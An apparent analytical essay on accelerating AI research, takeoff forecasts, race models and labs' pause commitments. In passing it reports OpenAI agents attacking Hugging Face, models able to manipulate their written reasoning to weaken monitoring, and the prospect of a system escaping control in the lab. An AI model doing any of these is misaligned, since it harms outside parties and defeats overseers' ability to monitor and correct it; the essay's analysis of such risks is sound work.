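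Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold for AI dramatically accelerating AI progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that, from her reading of the assessment and the policy, the threshold seemed to have been crossed already (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

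On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. The policy covers both observed and expected acceleration, and Anthropic said it was relying on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. This let it avoid endorsing METR's view of how fast it was already moving. But for anyone who hopes for a slow takeoff, it is at least as worrying that Anthropic expects AI to speed up progress further.

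### Agents inside OpenAI

OpenAI published its own figures in September. Until June 2026, its AI agents ran for fewer total hours than its researchers worked. By mid-August, they did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labour. The median researcher was using over $600 of computing a day on agents at public prices, and the tenth who used agents most were using more than $7,000.

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026, Fortune) describes the 3.1 days as research output, but OpenAI measured how long its agents ran. OpenAI has not shown that its scientific output grew in proportion, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI had acquired many more chips since 2025, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

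Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI still judged that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under direction, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

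A follow-up in November found uneven progress. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs OpenAI's models, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Many parts of the process therefore still need people, which slows it down. Whether that keeps the takeoff slow depends on how long people remain necessary. Under OpenAI's target, they would be needed in some of those roles for less than sixteen more months.

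### The forecasters change their minds

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later revised this to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them.

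Less than three months later, METR's assessment undermined those forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of their scenario. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. Unless developers deliberately slow down, all of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If both forecasts come true, the two milestones will be only months apart, which is a fast takeoff by the usual definition.

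Several methods gave different dates. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, gave July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on the share of its research automated by AI gave late 2027, while researchers' own reports of their productivity gave mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of the main model that matched METR's estimate gave a median date of February 2027.

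The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of these methods rely on data from Anthropic, and the most aggressive result depends on METR's guess about how much of the acceleration is due to AI. The forecast was also published quickly, with a warning that its modelling might contain errors. Since one report moved it so far, the next may move it back. Still, people who had thought carefully about the question had also expected less acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

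### Slow effects from fast research

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take a very different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), published the same day as the new forecasts. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but argue that how fast it changes society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find ways to make them faster.

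They also doubt that the usual measurements reveal much about recursive self-improvement. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check, which most evaluations use, and its performance on open-ended ones. In their own first tests, AI agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. Epoch AI similarly cautions that the acceleration of 2024 may not extend to tasks that are hard to check.

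This is a serious objection to the forecasts, because choosing what to investigate is open-ended work. If AI stays poor at it, research will speed up until that choice becomes the main constraint and then stop accelerating. But labs may not need an AI that can write a good paper by itself. At Anthropic, giving people much faster assistants was apparently enough to double the pace.

The other part of the argument is compatible with a fast takeoff in the laboratory. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (July 2026) argued that his view of AI as a "normal" technology holds unless something like recursive self-improvement creates a discontinuity, and that no milestone in a lab would suddenly put everyone out of work. He may be right about employment, since employers have to reorganise before they can replace people. Slow adoption gives much less protection against an accident,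 because a system could escape its developer's control in the lab, where it is already in use, before hospitals and law firms adopt it.

If research moves fast but its effects arrive slowly, most people have little experience of what the newest systems can do, and governments see little in the economy to alarm them. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want institutions to become more resilient whatever happens inside the labs.

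### What gradual deployment achieved

Releasing weaker systems first taught developers and the public some of what Altman had hoped. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, tightened the environments its models train in and extended its monitoring. The strategy was supposed to work this way, by revealing faults before they became catastrophes. OpenAI now publishes figures on how much of its research AI does, and METR has worked inside a frontier lab with unprecedented access.

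But the years of gradual progress did not produce a safe way to automate AI research. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement. Monitoring a model's written reasoning, a safety method developed in those years, is becoming less useful. According to Kahn, Pachocki warns that the newest models can manipulate their written reasoning and can sometimes complete complex tasks without it. Pachocki and others at the labs have called for a slower pace.

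Gradual deployment also failed to keep the public informed about the pace of progress. Mowshowitz points out that anyone looking only at released models could still see steady progress with a single jump at Mythos. The acceleration became clear only when METR added models that Anthropic had not released. A company can release its products gradually while an internal system does research for months before outsiders see it.

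AGI might have arrived even more suddenly if the labs had waited, and nobody can rerun the years since 2023 to find out. But the argument for building early assumed that scarce hardware would hold progress back, and at Anthropic the pace of progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute. If METR is right, any limit hardware imposed was too weak to prevent that. After slow years when AI was weak, research began to speed up as the systems became more dangerous.

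It is still too early to call the takeoff fast. World output is growing by a few per cent a year, far below the 19% or so that even a slow takeoff would bring by Christiano's test. A doubling of the research pace does not settle the question either, because the first year looks the same whether the pace then holds steady or keeps doubling. Three years will bring six years of progress at the old rate if the pace holds steady, but fourteen if it doubles every year, reaching four times the old rate in the second year and eight times in the third.

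Repeated measurements of the pace, with unreleased models included, would distinguish them. There is already a hint of compounding. The AI Futures Project ran one version of its model assuming that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May. If that is right and the factor was 1.7 in November, AI's contribution more than tripled in six months. But both numbers are rough, so the size of the increase is even less certain.

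Labs could also report how much of their progress comes from better algorithms. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a method in which a lab estimates how much more computing power a team would have needed to match a new model with the older model's algorithms, given about three months to adapt. Dividing that figure by the actual increase in computing power gives the contribution of algorithms. If this contribution keeps accelerating while computing power grows at a steady rate, AI is probably improving AI in a way that a shortage of chips will not stop. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted them along with other evidence.

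The work that people still do may give the most useful warning of a faster takeoff. In a slow takeoff, agents would need help with long tasks for years, and people would keep choosing the experiments. If the share of day-long tasks that need help falls quickly, if agents start to do much of the high-level planning, and if reviewers begin to accept agents' open-ended research, then the human part of the process is disappearing. By the earlier arithmetic, halving the slow part raises the pace from 1.8 to 3.2 times the old rate, and AI could make that change between one published report and the next.

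## Whether a lead buys safety

If research can speed up that quickly, a careful lab cannot count on a slow takeoff to give it time. Its lead may still give it some time, if the lab stops just short of building dangerous AI and uses the lead to work on safety.

Alexander (2026) defends this plan in *Against SURA*, which argues against the view he labels SURA, that a worried company has to stop by itself whatever its rivals do. He would prefer a global pause, hopefully lasting decades. If nobody can get one, he wants the leading companies that take alignment seriously to pause together for the length of their joint lead over the nearest company that doesn't. They would "burn the lead" on alignment research, then, just before the others finish, release a superintelligence they hope is aligned. He calls this dangerous but finds it hard to think of anything better for a world without a global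 pause.

Alexander wants the pause to come at the last moment because nearly superintelligent AIs would then be able to help researchers. A month then may be far more useful than a month now, provided the researchers recognise the moment when it comes.

A joint pause can also add a lot of time. Suppose a lab is one month ahead of a careful rival, which is two months ahead of a reckless one. The first lab can pause for one month if it expects the careful rival to keep going, and for up to three if it trusts that rival to pause too. The low opinion of OpenAI that Zarkesh and Coxon found at Anthropic could therefore leave the company with much less time than it hopes to use.

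### The lead over China

In the national version of the plan, the careful leader is the United States and the rival is China. Aschenbrenner wrote in Situational Awareness that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only to nuclear weapons. He thought democracies needed a "healthy lead" to have any margin for error in the volatile period around superintelligence's arrival.

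Amodei also fears that a hostile power will build powerful AI first, but he argues for slowing down. In September 2026, he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, and that coordinated pacing could provide this time without giving up America's lead. In November, he repeated that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wanted the United States to seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced chips. Anthropic has also described two scenarios for 2028, including one where authoritarian governments triumph "on the back of American compute". It argued that America mainly needs to avoid squandering the advantage it already has.

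Export controls can lengthen a country's lead by denying its rival chips, which slows the rival without hurrying the country's own labs. A company mostly lacks that option. It usually gets ahead by going faster, which can use up the time it hoped to gain. Suppose a reckless lab would reach the danger point in month 24 if the careful lab stayed behind. By racing, the careful lab gets there in month 20, but the competition also brings the reckless lab forward to month 22. The careful lab then pauses for two months to do safety work with the best models in the world, but the reckless lab still arrives two months earlier than it would have without the race.

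*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) objects that a national race could end in disaster in three ways: the United States might lose, the race might start a war, or both countries might lose control of AI. The risk of war is a particular problem for Aschenbrenner's argument, because other countries may feel threatened by the lead that reassures the leader. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines or make missile defences impenetrable. Even if neither is possible, a government that believes it is about to lose its nuclear deterrent may be quick to attack in a crisis.

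Rendall and colleagues, like Ó hÉigeartaigh, see little sign yet that China is determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, American labs have more room to slow down than Aschenbrenner's argument implies.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a different reason to worry less, arguing that safety measures would affect the race so little that it's unclear whether they would help or hurt America's position. This is a good answer to people who oppose any regulation for fear of China, but it doesn't cover a pause of several months, which would deliberately give up time in the race.

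Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that America's lead over China is too short to be useful by itself, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and the lead is nowhere near that long. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seems determined to race regardless, he would have American labs continue as slowly as they can without losing. He would therefore also use the lead to slow down, but as a fallback, whereas Amodei seems to think that a slowdown among democracies could achieve most of what is needed.

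### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is a simple model of how much safety competing teams would give up to win. Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds AI first. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team can therefore make up for lower capability by taking risks, and the larger *μ* is, the more capability matters.

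Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, so a team with no enmity doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows how capable it or the other is. If both choose the same safety level *s*, each wins half the time. If one team then cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* to it, so this raises its expected payoff by 0.01 × *s*. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster becomes 0.01 more likely, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. Cutting is therefore worthwhile for either team if *s* is above one half. Both end up at one half, where neither gains by changing its choice alone.

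The chance of disaster is then 50%. If both teams had chosen perfect safety, each would still have won half the time and there would have been no disaster.

The general formula for teams in this state of ignorance is *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. With five teams instead of two, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own victory riskier. Halving the enmity between the original two teams removes the danger completely, because neither minds losing enough to cut safety.

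More surprisingly, information can make disaster more likely. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, and stays at 67% if both capabilities are public. When skill matters twice as much (*μ* = 2), the chance is zero if neither team knows either capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know both. A team that doesn't know where it stands behaves like an average team, but one that knows it is weak, or sees a rival just behind, has a reason to take risks.

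When all capabilities are public, the leader in the model chooses a safety level equal to its lead in capability divided by the enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. This is the highest safety level that leaves the runner-up with no reason to take more risk to win. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. With half the enmity, the same lead gives a safety level of 0.4.

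Adding teams can make a race safer. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, only weak teams take risks, and having more teams makes it less likely that a weak one wins. Armstrong and colleagues still thought that encouraging teams to merge was usually the most helpful way to change the number of teams.

They also acknowledged that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build trust and reach agreements. In a more recent model by Fudenberg and Koh, which Gan (2026) describes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. Not knowing each other's capabilities may therefore help teams that have no hope of cooperating but harm teams that might cooperate.

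In the 2013 model, each team chooses its safety level once, so a leader can't pause to learn something and then continue. A team can also always choose perfect safety if it is willing to risk losing. But if nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, no team has that choice.

### Three labs and a common rule

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, added time to the analysis by modeling a takeoff from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three identical labs each choose a fixed share of their computing power for capability research, keep 5% for safety research, and use the rest to serve customers. Their computing power doubles every six months, and what they learn about safety makes every later model less dangerous.

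A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three labs own. If the labs avoid catastrophe, they compete for a commercial prize worth half of the industry's value at the end of takeoff. A one-year head start over a rival multiplies a lab's odds of beating that rival by about 2.5.

Gan assumed that takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, taking both figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He also assumed that racing labs would choose that speed, and set the strength of the competition accordingly. He then calculated that if a common rule bound all three labs and served their joint interests, takeoff would last 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

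| Labs and rules | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, common rule, at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

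In Gan's model, the three labs race mainly because speed helps them win the prize. If it didn't, they would still do some capability research, because they are impatient and each ignores the harm its speed does to the other two. But they would spend only 0.33% of their computing power on it, and takeoff would last 55 months. The prize accounts for 91% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule if it is removed first in the calculation, and 65% on average over the two possible orders.

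In Gan's model, adding a third lab to a race between two raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. The newcomer is no more careful than the others, so Gan measures the harm of one more competitor but leaves out the benefit Anthropic claimed, that joining the race could make it safer. He also assumes that three labs are no more dangerous in total than two moving at the same speed. When he instead has each lab add its own fixed amount of danger, labs may slow down as more of them join, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculated.

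One lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule because its rivals slow down only partly. Requiring more safety research doesn't stop the race either. If all three labs had to use 25% of their computing power for safety, they would use the other 75% for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 54%. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord, which sets up safety audits but no limit on speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

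His most surprising result is that if every lab published all its capability findings immediately, the labs would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. None could get ahead, so speed would no longer help a lab win the prize. Each lab's research would also advance all the others, so each would bear all the danger it added. Sutskever had come to the opposite conclusion in 2016, when he wanted OpenAI to share less as AGI came closer.

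The two conclusions differ because Gan's three labs are all alike and no outsider can read what they publish. In reality, labs publish late and keep some findings to themselves, and foreign competitors would learn from anything they released. Full openness would be much more dangerous if one of those competitors were reckless. But the result challenges the view that a lead is a safety measure, because in this model the labs are safer when none of them can get one.

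The labs in Gan's model also choose one research share for the whole of takeoff. They can't follow Alexander's recommendation to race until the last moment and then stop, so the model can't test whether it would work.

### How people race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave when they are ahead or behind. They paired participants, who each chose Safe or Unsafe in every round. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and paid more. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Every Unsafe choice added to the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

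The data did not support the predictions the researchers had registered in advance. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. Players' attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices either.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The opponent's last move was the most reliable predictor of a player's choice. In the researchers' fullest analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the leader's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That second result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers left out players' first-round choices.

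This modestly supports the idea that a lead makes people more careful, but only for players who were already playing safely. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the same estimates imply that a larger lead made another Unsafe choice slightly more likely. Winners had also chosen Unsafe more often than losers on average. A lab that gets ahead by cutting corners is more like these players than like the careful leader in the plan.

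Nobody predicted these patterns, so a new experiment is needed to confirm them. The game also differs from the real race in that a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. People might be more careful if they were endangering others, or less careful because others would share the harm.

### What a month of safety work buys

A lead is useful only if researchers can learn enough before it runs out. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, also by Gan, examines how fast they would have to learn. It uses the same 18-month takeoff with a 75% chance of catastrophe, but replaces the competing labs with a deadline. A regulator promises that the risk will never exceed roughly 1% a month. It also promises that no model will arrive more than a year late, because a rival country might have caught up by then.

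Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Bringing it under the ceiling means halving the danger almost six times. If a lab spent all its computing power on safety, each halving would take 2.9 months in the model, for a total of at least 17.2 months. The deadline is 30 months away, the original 18 plus the year's delay. Keeping both promises is therefore impossible if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the model assumes. With a lead of three months instead of a year, that threshold rises to 82%. Even these minimums are too low, because they leave no computing power for building the models.

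A lab can do better by pausing at the start. Computing power quadruples in a year in this model, so a lab that waits a year can run its original research programme with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, leaving the rest for more safety work or for customers. At the assumed productivity, the policy of this kind that keeps both promises with the smallest loss to customers begins with seven and a half months of safety research. Customers lose about 4% of the value they would have received over five years.

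The figures also give a rough idea of how much safety a shorter lead provides. The table shows the chance of catastrophe if a lab pauses at the start of takeoff and then develops AI at its original pace, excluding the small danger during the pause.

| Length of the pause | With the usual 5% of computing power on safety | With all computing power on safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| One month | 72% | 67% |
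| Three months | 66% | 50% |
| Six months | 56% | 29% |
| Twelve months | 39% | 8% |

How a lab uses a pause matters nearly as much as its length. In the model, three months with all the lab's computing power on safety achieve more than six months of ordinary safety work. This result depends on a guess about how well safety research scales, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of research removes. If it removes half as much as assumed, a lab needs six months of full effort to achieve what the table shows for three. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would make matters worse, since people would live with dangerous systems for longer.

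A commenter under the LessWrong post *Anthropic and taking technical philosophy more seriously* was less optimistic and guessed, with very low confidence, that a well-executed one-year pause would reduce the risk from about 40% to 20%. They said that putting half of a lab's staff and computing power into safety for two years would count as such a pause, because it would slow the lab by roughly a year.

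During Alexander's last-minute pause, researchers might learn much faster than during a pause at the start, because they would have nearly superintelligent help. The model in the table leaves this out. But a late pause can't undo the danger that people have already faced. In the model, three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the climb in capability, which at full speed takes only the last three months. A lab that stopped for three months at the halfway point and learned no faster than before would leave the chance of catastrophe at 58% or more, compared with 50% for stopping at the start. The lab would also have to choose the right moment within those last few months, while its models were improving faster than ever.

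Neither of Gan's models covers everything the plan involves. In one, rivals respond to each other but can't change pace. In the other, a lab can pause, but its rival is represented only by a date. A fuller model would need labs that differ in how careful they are and are unsure how close the others have come. It would also need to include theft, since a rival that steals the leader's model ends the lead at once.

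### The leads that exist

The best current figures for these leads are judgements by people close to the race. In November 2026, Amodei wrote that the American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The AI Futures Project puts the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. Amodei has an interest in making the race look close when he explains how far a delay sets Anthropic back, but his figure for the lead over China is slightly larger than the AI Futures Project's.

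The AI Futures Project also thinks the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. That is longer than the four to eight months, presumably because a country with fewer chips takes longer to make the same progress. The year is the more useful number for a country deciding how long it can pause.

The model's seven and a half months of safety research would fit within the one-year lead that the United States might have over China, but not within the few months that usually separate American companies. The national plan therefore looks much better than the company one, as long as all the American labs pause, because if only one does, the next American lab will overtake it long before China can.

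The effect of a delay also depends on what the lab stops doing. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called a very substantial delay in so close a race. Lifland reports that in his group's model, this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continued. He thinks the true effect is a little larger. Keeping each new model out of AI research for its first 60 to 90 days would do much more, postponing the full automation of that research by about two months. A lab can thus pause one activity for weeks and lose very little of its lead. The six weeks may still help Anthropic's safety staff by giving them more time to prepare for that model.

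### Less than a month

In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), CA23, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, describes the plan that Anthropic seems to be following, judging by its behaviour. On this account, the company is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control. It would then pause to use its lead for alignment research, complete the takeoff and gamble on a "pivotal act", a single action drastic enough to end the danger from everyone else's AI. CA23 thinks the strategy is deeply flawed, partly because Anthropic's lead will probably be less than a month.

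CA23 first concedes several points in the strategy's favor. It says that making humanity lastingly safe from AI is very hard, and that this is one of very few complete plans for doing so. If the risk of misaligned AI is negligible, the strategy might be the best one available. CA23 also says that people today are not especially moral, which could be a reason for Anthropic to gain power, and that Anthropic's models are obviously less misaligned in ordinary use than OpenAI's. It adds that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy, and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

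Much of this can be true even if Anthropic has no lead it can use to pause. The company can influence laws and competitors without ever pausing, and it has little reason to pause if misalignment is a negligible risk. The most direct defence of the plan is that hardly anyone has a complete alternative, but even a complete plan fails if one of its stages needs more time than the company will have.

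CA23's figure of less than a month is shorter than the few months Amodei describes, but he was describing the usual lead, whereas CA23 predicts the lead that will remain when Anthropic needs it. The lead could shrink as research speeds up if, as in Kokotajlo's example of the two cars, the labs share most of their discoveries. It would grow instead if the unreleased models Anthropic uses for research speed up its work more than its rivals' models speed up theirs.

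Anthropic also can't safely pause for the full length of its lead. It doesn't know exactly how far behind its rivals are, because their best models may be secret too. If it believes it is two months ahead but could be wrong by a month in either direction, it has to resume after one month or accept a serious chance of being overtaken. A lab whose lead is less than a month may be unable to tell whether it is ahead.

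If CA23 is right, the table suggests that pausing alone would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 67% at best. With three times the lead, the chance would still be about 50%. Starting from a much lower estimate of the danger gives lower numbers, but a month would still remove only about a fifth of the risk. Anthropic's plan could work in so short a time only if its nearly superintelligent assistants made safety research many times more productive than the model assumes. Alexander expects them to help a great deal, but their own trustworthiness would be in doubt.

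The remaining way to get more time is to bring other labs into the pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), a reply to Alexander, proposes a way to do this without an agreement. One lab would announce that it has stopped capability research, on terms that suit its own teams, and move the staff to alignment and products. It would invite other companies and governments to help refine and strengthen the terms, and would start training again if nobody followed.

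This would use up fairly little of a lab's lead and show whether the other labs really want to slow down. But Irving points out that the lab would have to judge from ambiguous evidence, such as a rival's promise or an unusually quiet month, whether its pause was working, and that companies don't tend to act on such evidence. A trial also uses up a larger share of a shorter lead. Two weeks is about a sixth of a three-month lead, but at least half of the lead that CA23 expects Anthropic to have.

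## Whether the labs acted on their beliefs when it was costly

Anthropic once promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures, whether or not its rivals paused too (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). It withdrew the promise in February 2026, before it had reached the capability levels at which it expected to have trouble keeping it.

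### The promise to pause alone

In its original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic defined dangerous levels of capability and the safeguards each required. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon, for example, needed stronger filters against misuse and better protection against theft. If a model was about to reach a level and the safeguards weren't ready, the policy required Anthropic to pause the model's development and release.

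Anthropic's commitment to pause always had an exception. According to GovAI, the first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards an imminent global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people still thought the pause was binding, and GovAI faults Anthropic for not correcting them.

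Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic keeps its existing protections whatever its rivals do, but treats most stronger ones as recommendations for the whole industry. It promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate or dramatically speed up a top research team's work, in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

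Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic's founders justified the company by pointing to careless rivals, so the new rule lets it continue in the situation it has always expected. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has the appendix on competitors.

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others continued with weak protections, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It said this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that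 the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) described what had gone wrong since 2023. It had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act too. But the evidence was ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those results didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the end. Washington had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And the research organisation RAND had said that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

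These are good reasons to doubt that the old policy would have worked. That policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Karnofsky, who led the revision and had pushed for it for about a year, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. GovAI had already thought a real pause unlikely, and preferred an openly weaker policy to a strict one that Anthropic would not follow.

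But a promise to pause is valuable mainly because keeping it may be expensive. Anthropic reported that it had unilaterally put its third level of safeguards in place "at reasonable costs". It stopped promising the higher levels, which it expected to be much harder to meet, before reaching them, so nobody found out whether it would have accepted the expense. GovAI also points out that an actual pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have spurred others to act, whereas reporting that the risk is unacceptable and then justifying the model's release will not have the same effect. According to Mowshowitz, many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and some concluded that no lab's safety promises are worth anything.

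### Other promises under pressure

Anthropic had changed its policy at a convenient moment before. In May 2025 it activated its third level of safeguards for the first time. On May 14 it also narrowed the security standard for that level, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic said the biological danger came from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft. That may be right, but Anthropic reached this conclusion in the same month it had to meet the standard.

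The February 2026 revision loosened two more commitments. Anthropic had planned to secure future models against theft by governments, and now only recommends that the industry do so. It had also promised that, once a model could fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher, it would write an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. It now only recommends a similar argument, at a higher threshold. These changes soon mattered, because by November Anthropic was telling investors that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research.

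OpenAI has given itself similar flexibility. In April 2025 it revised its Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of Anthropic's policy, to let it adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would publicly acknowledge any such adjustment.

OpenAI's older promise, to stop competing with a careful project that was close to AGI and assist it instead, has also become more relevant. On the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts, Anthropic may well meet the trigger that OpenAI's Charter suggests. OpenAI has kept competing, though it could argue that Anthropic is not careful enough or that OpenAI is just as close to AGI. Anthropic was more candid, explaining why it rewrote its own inconvenient promise, while OpenAI left its promise out of its new principles without comment. But both companies remained free to continue.

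### Holding back Mythos

Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February 2026, the month it dropped its promise to pause. Constantin, citing Amodei's October defence of the company, reports that only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use the models until June. By June, Anthropic had built stronger safeguards against their use for hacking. Amodei wrote, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

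Part of those four months would probably have passed anyway, because labs test and prepare a new model before they sell it. OpenAI spent six months doing this with GPT-4. About two months passed between the public announcement of Mythos Preview and the general release of Fable, a version with guardrails. Anthropic therefore lost between almost no time and four months of general sales because of the restriction, and two months is perhaps a fair guess.

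Withholding the model hurt Anthropic's research less than its business. Anthropic's staff could use the model while outsiders could not, and they thought it made them several times more productive. A lab that withholds a model from customers but not from its researchers loses revenue and some of its commercial lead, but its next model need not come any later. Withholding also makes the current model harder for rivals to copy by training on its answers.

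The business newsletter Stratechery sympathised with a more cynical view. *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* describes people who regard Anthropic's warnings as "scare-mongering for the sake of marketing", and notes how soon Fable followed a model that was supposedly too dangerous to release. But in the meantime Anthropic had added the safeguards it said it was waiting for. The danger also seems to have been real, even if the warnings were good publicity. In October, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, could nearly match Mythos at exploiting software flaws. If that is right, the first defenders to get access had up to eight months to prepare before a rival model came close.

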